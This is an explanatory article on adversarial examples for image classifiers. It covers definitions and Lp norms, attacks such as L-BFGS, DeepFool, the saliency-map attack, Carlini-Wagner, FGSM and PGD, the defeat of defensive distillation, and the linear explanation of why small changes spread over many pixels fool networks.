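# Adversarial examples in image classification, and imperceptibility as their criterion

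## Images, classifiers and the definition of an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, without changing the correct answer. The best-known examples are images. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes a typical case in which a neural network labels a photograph of a lion correctly but labels a slightly changed copy "library", even though a person sees no difference between the two.

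Some researchers study such inputs for security, since people have reasons to get a picture, an email or a program past an automatic filter. Others study them because they reveal a difference between machine and human vision. Much of this work requires the change to be hard or impossible to see. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that many papers take that requirement for granted.

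### Pictures as lists of numbers

A digital picture is a grid of pixels. A grey-scale pixel is one number, its brightness, and a colour pixel is three, for red, green and blue. Each number usually has 8 bits and so ranges from 0 to 255, though researchers usually divide by 255 to scale the values to between 0 and 1. The numbers, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number.

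Three datasets are common in this field. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each a grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, or a vector of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The version of ImageNet that most papers use has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly take these at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per picture.

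A classifier is a function from such vectors to labels. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a network with fixed parameters turns a picture $x$ into one raw score per class, the logits $Z(x)$. A function named softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people treat as probabilities:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

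The label $C(x)$ is the class with the largest of these. Carlini and Wagner write $C^*(x)$ for the correct label, which can differ from $C(x)$.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's output fits a given label. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives that label. It is about 0.01 if the probability is 99% and about 4.6 if it is 1%. Training computes how the loss changes with the network's parameters and adjusts them to reduce it. The same calculation can be done for the picture, with the parameters held fixed. This gives the input gradient, a vector with one entry for every value in the picture. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose a little.

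A decision boundary separates the region of input space where a network outputs "lion" from the region where it outputs "library". It is the set of points where the two classes tie for the highest logit. Changing an image's label means moving the image across a boundary.

### The size of a change, and the terms of an attack

The perturbation is the difference $r = x' - x$ between the altered picture and the original. Researchers measure its size with an Lp norm:

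$$\|r\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |r_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$, the Lp norm is Euclidean length. As $p$ grows without limit, the largest entry dominates, so the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. L0 counts the values that changed. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so a changed pixel adds one to L0 no matter how many of its three colour values changed.

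The norms can give very different sizes for the same change. Raising every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 of the 255 steps brightens it slightly. The L2 size of this change is about 1.74, the L-infinity size is 0.03, and all 1,024 pixels count towards L0. Turning one black pixel white in the same picture gives almost the same L2 size, 1.73, but L-infinity is 1, the maximum, and L0 is 1, the minimum for any change.

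An attacker's budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in a stated norm. As the two changes above show, a budget is meaningless without its norm. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason for choosing L-infinity. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its output when every value has changed by less than that.

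An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. Some labels are harder to produce than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a randomly chosen target, the easiest target and the hardest. The older security literature uses these words differently. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls the two kinds of attack "error-generic" and "error-specific", and keeps "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or set of samples.

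In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute input gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and can typically only submit pictures and see the labels the model returns. A black-box attacker can still train a substitute model, attack that, and rely on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one model to work on another. Carlini and Wagner cite this approach as a reason to assume white-box access. Biggio and Roli point out that a black-box attacker always knows something about the model. For example, anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

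### The definition

A picture $x'$, made from an original $x$, is an adversarial example if three things hold:

- The model classifies the original correctly: $C(x) = C^*(x)$.
- The change is small enough to leave the correct answer as it was: $C^*(x') = C^*(x)$.
- The model's answer changes: $C(x') \neq C(x)$, or, in a targeted attack, $C(x')$ equals the chosen wrong label.

A program can check the model's answers for the original and altered images by running the model on each and comparing the results with the original's dataset label. It cannot check in the same way that this label is still correct for the altered image, because that depends on what people would call the image, and no dataset has a label for an image the attack has just created. Researchers therefore use a norm in place of human judgement. They require $\|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon$ and assume that the correct label stays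 the same everywhere within the budget $\epsilon$. Carlini and Wagner use norms this way while conceding that none of them measures perceived similarity perfectly.

Limiting how much an image can change does not guarantee that its correct label stays clear. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. They limited the total change in grey level across the image (the L1 norm) to 5,000 steps, equivalent to turning about twenty of the 784 pixels from black to white. In one version of the attack, they added a term that pulled the image towards typical 7s. They wrote that the result closely resembled a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The change was within the limit, but "3" was no longer obviously the correct label.

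A visible change can also leave the correct label unchanged. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed every pixel to change by 0.25, a quarter of the whole range. They argued that this was acceptable because MNIST pixels amount to "ink" or "no ink" and people can easily read the altered digits. Gilmer and colleagues call a perturbation indistinguishable if nobody can detect it next to the original, and content-preserving if the picture still shows the same thing, however obvious the change. The definition above requires only that the content be preserved. An indistinguishable perturbation meets this requirement because it leaves the right answer unchanged, but a perturbation does not have to be indistinguishable to meet it.

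Gilmer and colleagues found no consistent definition of "adversarial example" in the literature. They adopted a broader one that includes any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it was made by changing an original image. Imperceptibility only makes sense as a criterion under the narrower definition, which requires an original to compare the new image with.

### Errors of other kinds

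Every classifier makes some mistakes on unmodified images. These ordinary test errors don't count as adversarial examples, because the model must classify the original image correctly. Without this requirement, as Carlini and Wagner note, an attacker facing a classifier with 80% accuracy would succeed on a fifth of the images without changing them. A low error rate does not protect a classifier from adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network on MNIST that misclassified only 1.54% of the test digits, yet they report finding a close adversarial example for every sample they tried, on this network and on all the others in their study.

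Random noise causes far fewer errors than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST networks with two hidden layers. Perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel made the network they were computed for misclassify every picture. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger, caused no errors on the same networks. At a standard deviation of 1, a person could hardly read the digits, but the networks still classified about half of them correctly. The gap grows with the number of dimensions. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives the example of a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, where random noise must be at least 15 times as large as the adversarial perturbation to have a comparable effect.

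Networks can also label images that are meaningless to people with near certainty. Nguyen and colleagues produced such images by repeatedly mutating random pixels and keeping the changes that raised a network's confidence. In fewer than 50 rounds, they had patterns that an MNIST network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence, though the patterns looked nothing like digits. The method was less effective against an ImageNet network, reaching 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes after 20,000 rounds. These images are failures of the network and would count as adversarial examples under the broad definition, but not under the narrow one, because they have no correctly classified original and no correct label to preserve.

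In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model is faulty. An adversarial example changes only the input to a model already in use, which security researchers call evasion. NIST, the US standards institute, lists evasion and poisoning as separate classes of attack in its taxonomy. Backdoor attacks have some features of both, since the attacker corrupts the model in advance and later presents an input containing a trigger. Biggio and Roli reproduce a case in which a network mistakes a stop sign with such a trigger for a speed-limit sign. This attack belongs with poisoning because the altered sign works only if the model has already been tampered with.

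### Spam filters, evasion attacks and the smoothness assumption

Evasion is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter. Such a filter adds up a weight for each word, so a spammer could misspell the words that counted most heavily against the message, or add words common in legitimate mail. The edits were visible, but the message only had to remain readable to people, which is the same requirement as the middle part of the definition above. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues set out a general taxonomy that separated attacks on training from attacks at the time of use.

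For some years afterwards, researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist evasion better than linear ones had. Biggio and colleagues ended that hope with a paper at a conference in Prague in September 2013. They used the gradient of the classifier's score to decide how to change an input, within a maximum distance from the original, and evaded nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks as well as linear models.

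Szegedy and colleagues arrived at almost the same technique that December from a different starting point. According to Biggio and Roli, the group was trying to find out what deep networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's label for it. They expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the changes they found were nearly invisible.

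Szegedy and colleagues describe a smoothness prior, the assumption that for a training picture $x$ and a small enough radius $\epsilon$, the network should give the correct class a high probability at $x + r$ for every perturbation $r$ with $\|r\| < \epsilon$. They justify it by observing that imperceptibly tiny changes do not normally alter what a picture shows, but they report that it does not hold for deep networks. In a sample of 64 adversarial pictures for AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. The network labelled every altered picture displayed in the paper "ostrich". Their evidence that the changes were imperceptible was the printed pictures and the distortion figures, and they report no trial with human observers.

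They could not fully explain why networks do so well on test sets if adversarial pictures lie next to virtually every test picture. They tentatively suggested that adversarial pictures sit in pockets of extremely low probability, scattered densely through the space like the rational numbers among the reals. A test set would then almost never contain one, although there would always be one nearby. They said they did not know how common the pockets were. Sampling at random around a picture would seldom hit one, so they searched for them by optimisation.

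## How the original attacks find a perturbation

The original attacks, which researchers published between 2013 and 2017, are white-box attacks that use gradients to choose a perturbation. They differ mainly in how they keep it small. Some minimise the size of the perturbation, on condition that the label changes:

$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+r) \neq C^*(x)$$

Others fix a budget $\epsilon$ beforehand and raise the loss as far as they can within it. With $L$ for the loss and $y$ for the correct label, the problem becomes:

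$$\max_r L(x+r,\, y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|r\| \leq \epsilon$$

A minimising attack gives a distance for each picture, and researchers usually report the average. A budgeted attack either fools the network or fails, so researchers report its success rate. For any picture and norm there is some smallest distance $d$ at which the label changes, and a budgeted attack can succeed only if its budget $\epsilon$ is at least $d$. None of the attacks below is guaranteed to find $d$ for a deep network. A poor search returns a distance larger than $d$, or fails at a budget where a better search would succeed, and either result makes the network look more robust than it is.

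### A classifier with three inputs

A linear classifier is simple enough to solve exactly. Take a picture of three pixels, each between 0 and 1, and a classifier that computes the score

$$f(x) = x_1 - 2x_2 + 2x_3$$

and answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. At $x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5)$ the score is $0.6 - 0.6 + 1.0 = 1$, so the answer is "A". The decision boundary is the plane where $f(x) = 0$, and an attacker has to lower the score by 1 to reach it. How far away that is depends on the norm.

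In L2, the shortest route to a plane runs perpendicular to it. Write $w = (1, -2, 2)$ for the weights. The shortest perturbation then has a formula, on which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an attack:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

Here $\|w\|_2 = \sqrt{1 + 4 + 4} = 3$, so the perturbation is $-\tfrac{1}{9}(1, -2, 2)$ and its length is $1/3$.

The L-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so the attacker moves all three pixels by the full $\epsilon$, each in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by $\epsilon(1 + 2 + 2) = 5\epsilon$, so it reaches the boundary at $\epsilon = 0.2$.

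An L0 attack changes as few pixels as possible, by as much as necessary. Here one pixel is enough, because raising $x_2$ from 0.3 to 0.8 lowers the score by 1 and reaches the boundary. Lowering $x_3$ by 0.5 would also reach the boundary, but $x_3$ would then be 0 and could go no lower. Changing $x_1$ alone cannot work, since it would have to fall to $-0.4$, and pixel values can't be negative.

| Norm minimised | Perturbation | Altered picture | L2 size | L-infinity size | Pixels changed |
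|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.111, 0.222, −0.222) | (0.489, 0.522, 0.278) | 0.333 | 0.222 | 3 |
| L-infinity | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.346 | 0.2 | 3 |
| L0 | (0, 0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three altered pictures lie exactly on the boundary, and a slightly longer step in the same direction produces the label "B". Each perturbation is the smallest only in its own norm. The one-pixel change, for instance, is 50% longer in L2 than the smallest L2 change.

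A budgeted attack on the same classifier either succeeds or fails within its budget. With an L-infinity budget of 0.15, an attacker can lower the score only to 0.25, and the classifier still outputs "A". With a budget of 0.25, the score falls to −0.25 and the output changes to "B".

### The L-BFGS attack

The decision boundaries of a deep network are curved, and no formula gives the distance to them, so Szegedy and colleagues searched numerically. For a chosen wrong label $t$, they looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 length that makes the network assign the label $t$ and keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The second condition, called a box constraint, ensures that the result is a valid image.

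The condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser. A label stays the same until the picture crosses a boundary and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a term for the loss on the target label, which changes smoothly:

$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + L(x+r,\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the perturbation's size counts relative to the loss. For a given $c$, the attack solves the problem using a version of L-BFGS that handles box constraints. L-BFGS is a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The attack repeats the calculation for different values of $c$, which is called a line search.

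If $c$ is very large, the optimiser hardly changes the picture and the label stays the same. If $c$ is very small, the optimiser lowers the loss but changes the picture more than necessary. The adversarial picture closest to the original comes from the largest $c$ that still produces the target label. Szegedy and colleagues describe their search as one for the minimum $c$, which does not fit their printed formula. Carlini and Wagner restate it more safely as a search for whichever $c$ gives the smallest successful perturbation. The method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is an approximation.

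This method was good enough to produce the AlexNet "ostrich" pictures described in the previous section. Szegedy and colleagues state that they chose these examples at random and did not select the best ones afterwards. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the perturbation's L2 length divided by the square root of the number of values.

They also used the attack to compare six MNIST classifiers, measuring the average distortion needed to reduce each one's accuracy on the training set to zero. It was 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers, and 0.086 for a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that first learns to reconstruct its inputs. The highest figure, 0.14, came from a linear classifier trained with an extreme penalty on large weights, but that model was also far less accurate, getting 20% of the unaltered test digits wrong.

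### DeepFool

L-BFGS was slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed it on a laptop at more than 4 seconds per picture for a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network. Their own attack, DeepFool, applies the L2 formula from the three-pixel example repeatedly.

For a classifier with two classes, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current picture, and pretend that the score is linear with that gradient.
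2. Move the picture to the boundary of this imaginary linear classifier, using the formula.
3. Check the real network's answer. If it has not changed, go back to the first step from the new position.

DeepFool tends to converge to a point exactly on the boundary, so it ends by multiplying the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the picture across. With more than two classes, there is one boundary for each rival class. In every round, DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients, then steps towards the nearest boundary. The attack is therefore untargeted. In one published example, a whale becomes a "turtle" because that was the closest other class.

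Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. They report the perturbation's length as a percentage of the picture's length. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average was 2.3%, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS, and each picture took about 1.1 seconds. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the average was 0.19%, and each picture took 0.8 seconds on a graphics card. They give no L-BFGS figures for ImageNet, where they considered the older method too slow to use.

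To measure robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. defined a classifier's robustness at a picture as the length of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. Their algorithm, DeepFool, only estimates this length. At each step it moves toward the decision boundary that looks nearest, and they acknowledge that it may not reach the one that is actually nearest. They believed that its perturbations were close to minimal because they were very small, but Carlini and Wagner soon found much smaller ones.

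### The saliency-map attack

Both of these attacks spread the change over the whole picture. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, aimed instead to change few pixels, which makes theirs an L0 attack. It is targeted and picks pixels one pair at a time.

The attack starts from what they call the forward derivative. This is a table with one entry for every combination of input pixel and output class, giving the rate at which that class's output would rise if the pixel became brighter. From this table the attacker computes a saliency map, a score for each pixel $i$ that is high if brightening the pixel helps the target class $t$ and hurts the others:

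$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \left| \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

The score is zero if brightening the pixel would lower the target class's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. A similar map scores how useful it would be to darken each pixel.

Few single pixels pass both tests. A pixel with a large derivative of 5 for the target class is still ruled out if it also raises the other classes by a negligible 0.1. Papernot and colleagues therefore scored pixels in pairs, so that one pixel could offset a small shortfall in the other. The algorithm sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the derivatives and repeats. It stops when the network outputs the target label, when no pixels are left to try, or when it has changed more than a permitted share of the picture.

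On an MNIST network, the attack by Papernot and colleagues made the network give digits a chosen wrong label 97.10% of the time. It changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and took less than a second per picture. Each changed pixel becomes fully white, which leaves bright speckles on the digit. Papernot and colleagues write that the changes must remain indistinguishable to people, but they also describe their examples as speckled digits, and their abstract claims that people still classify them correctly. It is much more plausible that people can still classify the digits correctly than that they can't see the changes.

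They also ran the attack on a blank picture, targeting each digit in turn. For 0, 2, 3 and 5, the pixels the attack filled in formed a recognisable digit, which might suggest that the network had learned roughly what those digits look like. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with stronger attacks, which needed fewer changes, and none of the results was recognisable.

### Carlini and Wagner's three attacks

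Carlini and Wagner went back to the approach of Szegedy and colleagues, a size term plus a label term, and tested which version of it worked best. They tried seven ways of expressing "the network answers $t$" as a quantity to minimise. The best was based on the logits, the raw scores before softmax:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner part is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target, so it falls below zero when the target takes the lead. An attacker can raise the constant $\kappa$ to require a larger lead, so that the network gives the wrong answer with high confidence. In their main experiments $\kappa$ is 0, so $f$ stops falling at zero, when the target ties with the leading class, and the optimiser then only has to reduce the size of the perturbation.

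Using logits matters a great deal. One of the other six candidates computed the same gap from the probabilities, and it succeeded on random targets 44% of the time, while the logit version always succeeded. Cross-entropy, which Szegedy and colleagues had used, also always succeeded, but its perturbations were about a quarter longer.

Carlini and Wagner explain the weakness of the probability-based versions by following the network's output along a straight line from the original picture to an adversarial one. The target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and then steep. The label term needs an enormous weight for the search to make progress on the flat part, and for one of the probability-based versions this weight averaged a million. Once the curve steepens, that weight is far too large, and the optimiser moves quickly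 towards the target label without keeping the distance small.

Their second change concerned the box constraint. They wrote the altered picture as

$$x + r = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(v) + 1\big)$$

and searched over $v$. Since $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel value lies between 0 and 1 whatever $v$ is. This removes the constraint, and any general-purpose optimiser will do. They used one called Adam. The full L2 attack is then

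$$\min_v \; \Big\|\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(v)+1\big) - x\Big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(v)+1\big)\Big)$$

In this formula $c$ multiplies the label term, so the smallest $c$ for which the attack succeeds gives the adversarial image closest to the original. The attack finds this $c$ with 20 rounds of binary search, each running the optimiser for up to 10,000 steps. It also starts from several random points near the original to avoid getting stuck in a poor local solution.

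The L0 attack starts with every pixel free to change and runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it estimates how much each pixel contributed to the result, restores the least useful one to its original value and locks it. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer succeed by changing only the remaining pixels. The saliency-map attack works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding to them.

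The L-infinity attack needed a different adjustment because the norm depends only on the largest change. An optimiser that shrinks that change may let the next-largest grow, so the search alternates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold. Whenever the attack brought all the changes below the threshold, they lowered the threshold by 10% and ran the attack again.

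Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on 1,000 images from each dataset. To give an MNIST digit a random wrong label, their L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, while the better of two versions of the saliency-map attack changed 45. In L2 distance, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, while theirs averaged 1.36 and 0.17 for the easiest target. The average distance to the boundary on the CIFAR-10 network was therefore at most a fifth of DeepFool's estimate.

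The saliency-map attack could not run on ImageNet, because a picture of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours has about $2^{36}$ pairs of values to consider at every step. Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack could give an ImageNet picture any chosen label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one brightness step in 255.

They write that their attacks found closer examples than earlier ones in every norm and on every dataset. But in their own figures, an older gradient attack did slightly better in L-infinity on CIFAR-10 with the easiest target (0.0078 against 0.0092). The gain in L-infinity was generally small. The L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than its predecessors, although no attack took more than a few minutes per picture.

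### The defeat of defensive distillation

The choice of objective turned out to decide whether one well-known defence worked. Defensive distillation, which came from the same research group as the saliency-map attack, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It trains a network in three stages:

1. Train a first network with a modified softmax that divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even.
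2. Run the first network on the training pictures and record its probabilities for every class, for example 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, also at temperature $T$. When it is in use, set the temperature back to 1.

Training the second network on graded answers was meant to make it overfit less and have fewer blind spots. The protection seemed to grow with the temperature. On MNIST, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at a temperature of 1, 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

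Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS fails on distilled networks because the gradients round to zero. During training, the second network has to produce confident answers even though the softmax divides its logits by 100, so it learns to make the logits about 100 times larger. They measured the average total size of the logits at 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax turns these larger logits into a probability of almost exactly 1 for one class and almost exactly 0 for the rest. The gradients become too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so L-BFGS has no direction to follow and stops where it started.

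Distilled networks still had adversarial pictures. L-BFGS no longer failed when Carlini and Wagner gave it their logit objective, and their own three attacks succeeded on 100% of pictures in all three norms. For random targets, the average L2 size of the perturbation rose from 1.76 on an ordinary network to 2.2 on a distilled one for MNIST, and from 0.33 to 0.60 for CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner say that distillation adds almost no value. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, but 0.60 is still about a third of the size of the slight brightening described in the previous section.

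Other attacks had failed for other reasons. One version of the saliency-map attack already used logits, but it gave changes in all logits equal weight, even for classes that had no chance of being predicted, and the larger logits made this flaw worse. The fast gradient sign method, described next, still failed after Carlini and Wagner rescaled the logits, and they could not explain why.

A defence can therefore appear strong because the attack is weak. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, give the same reason for publishing standard implementations of these attacks. Without a standard implementation, a model may score well in a robustness test only because someone programmed the attack badly.

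### The fast gradient sign method

With a fixed budget, the attacker no longer has to balance size against success. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest attack of this kind in 2014. It computes the input gradient once and moves every value by the whole budget, up or down, according to the sign of its gradient entry:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method applies the L-infinity solution from the three-pixel example to a network's loss, treating the loss as linear. For a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after the attack, with a budget of 0.25.

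The best-known illustration in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet labelled "gibbon" after the attack. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.007 on GoogLeNet's input scale, equivalent to one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

On MNIST, again with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.25, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. These perturbations are much larger than those that minimising attacks find. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 7, nearly four times the average length for the MNIST networks with hidden layers that Szegedy and colleagues attacked.

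Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use during training, and they did not claim that it found the smallest change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with DeepFool, using for each network the smallest perturbation size at which the fast method fooled the network on 90% of pictures. On GoogLeNet, the fast method's perturbations were about 25 times as long as DeepFool's in L2. Measuring in L2 puts the fast method at a disadvantage, because it was designed for L-infinity. When they measured both attacks in L-infinity, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the fast method's perturbations were two to three times as large as DeepFool's. They also suggested that perturbations of the size the fast method needs on MNIST can change the digit a picture actually shows, in which case the result is no longer an adversarial example.

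### Many small steps

The fast method uses a single gradient for the whole perturbation, but the gradient at the original picture may be a poor guide a few steps away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, recomputed it at each step. Their basic iterative method changes each value by one brightness level per step, then clips the picture, resetting any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original or left the range from 0 to 255. They ran it for $\min(\epsilon + 4,\, 1.25\epsilon)$ steps, so an $\epsilon$ of 8 allowed 10 steps and an $\epsilon$ of 16 allowed 20. That was enough for a value to reach the edge of its permitted range and sometimes move back.

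The attack also has a targeted version. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The targeted version aims for the class the network rates least probable for the original picture, which produces mistakes such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

Kurakin and colleagues tested all three methods against the Inception v3 network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The fast method halved the network's accuracy even at a budget of 2 brightness steps, but raising the budget to 32 lowered it little further. Accuracy approached zero only as the budget neared 128, by which point people could not recognise the pictures either. The iterative methods fooled the network more often and with finer changes. The targeted version made it misclassify most pictures even at fairly small budgets. In later experiments,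 Kurakin and colleagues kept to budgets of 16 or less because they expected people to see such changes as slight noise, if at all, though they do not report testing this on observers.

The advantage of small steps is clearest when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner tested both methods with random targets. The fast method succeeded on 42% of images in MNIST, 51% in CIFAR-10 and 2% in ImageNet, even though it was allowed any budget that worked. The iterative method succeeded on at least 99% of images in each dataset.

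### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that the iterative method is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. Each round takes a step of size $\alpha$ and then moves the picture to the nearest point within the budget, an operation written $\Pi$:

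$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\big)\Big)$$

For an L-infinity budget, clipping gives the nearest point. Mądry and colleagues changed the attack to start from a random point within the budget instead of the original picture, and repeated it from many such points. Repeating the attack shows whether the result depends on the starting point. If it does, a network that withstands one attempt may still be fooled by an attack that starts elsewhere.

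The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the perturbation budget, so the starting point of projected gradient descent (PGD) could affect how strong an attack it finds. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tests this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at different peaks, about as far apart as points picked at random, but the peaks were almost equally high and none stood out. The loss also levelled off after a small number of steps.

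From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary and used it for adversarial training. Their evidence comes from experiments on small pictures, and they accept that isolated, higher maxima of the loss could exist that gradient methods do not find. The conjecture also depends on usable gradients. If a distilled network's gradients round to zero, the formula above leaves the picture unchanged, even though there are adversarial examples close by.

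The success rates in this section are mainly of historical interest because they come from networks about a decade old. Current evaluations commonly use either PGD with several random starts or AutoAttack, a more reliable combination of different attacks. Durgule (2026), for example, used PGD with 20 steps and three restarts in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*.

### Random noise

The three-pixel example shows why random noise does far less damage than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Suppose an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.25 moves each pixel up or down by the full amount at random. Only one of the eight possible combinations (down, up, down) changes the answer. In the other seven, at least one pixel raises the score and cancels some of the effect of the rest.

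The effects of random noise cancel out far more thoroughly across 784 pixels than across a few. Goodfellow and colleagues note that random noise with an average of zero has, on average, no effect on a linear score. They also trained maxout networks on digits with random noise added, to test whether this would protect them from the fast gradient sign method. The networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked digits, about the same as the network trained without noise.

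In Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiments, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused networks with two hidden layers to misclassify only about 5% of digits, even though the noise was about five times as large as the adversarial perturbations.

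## Why tiny changes to many pixels add up

The attacks in the previous section show that small perturbations can fool a classifier, but not why. Several explanations start from the number of values in an image, but they differ on why that number matters and whether any classifier could avoid its effect.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear classifier, like the three-pixel one in the previous section. If $w$ is its list of weights, a perturbation $r$ changes the score of a picture $x$ by $w \cdot r$:

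$$w \cdot (x + r) = w \cdot x + w \cdot r$$

As before, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ moves every value by the full amount. If each value moves in the direction of its weight's sign, every term in the sum is positive. With $n$ values and an average weight size of $m$, the total is

$$w \cdot r = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

The budget limits each value separately, so it stays the same however many values there are, but the change in the score grows in proportion to the number of values, $n$.

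For an ImageNet picture with $n = 150{,}528$ values, an average weight size of 0.01 and a maximum change of one brightness step (1/255) per value, each value shifts the score by about 0.00004 on average, and together they shift it by about 5.9. If a two-class classifier gives the original picture a score of 3, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the correct class, the attack lowers the score to −2.9 and that confidence to 5%.

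With random signs, most of the contributions cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical total is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.015, which is smaller than the aligned change by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ (388 here). The classifier's confidence stays at 95%.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to steganography, hiding a message in an ordinary picture. A linear model responds to patterns that line up with its weights, even if other patterns in the picture are far stronger.

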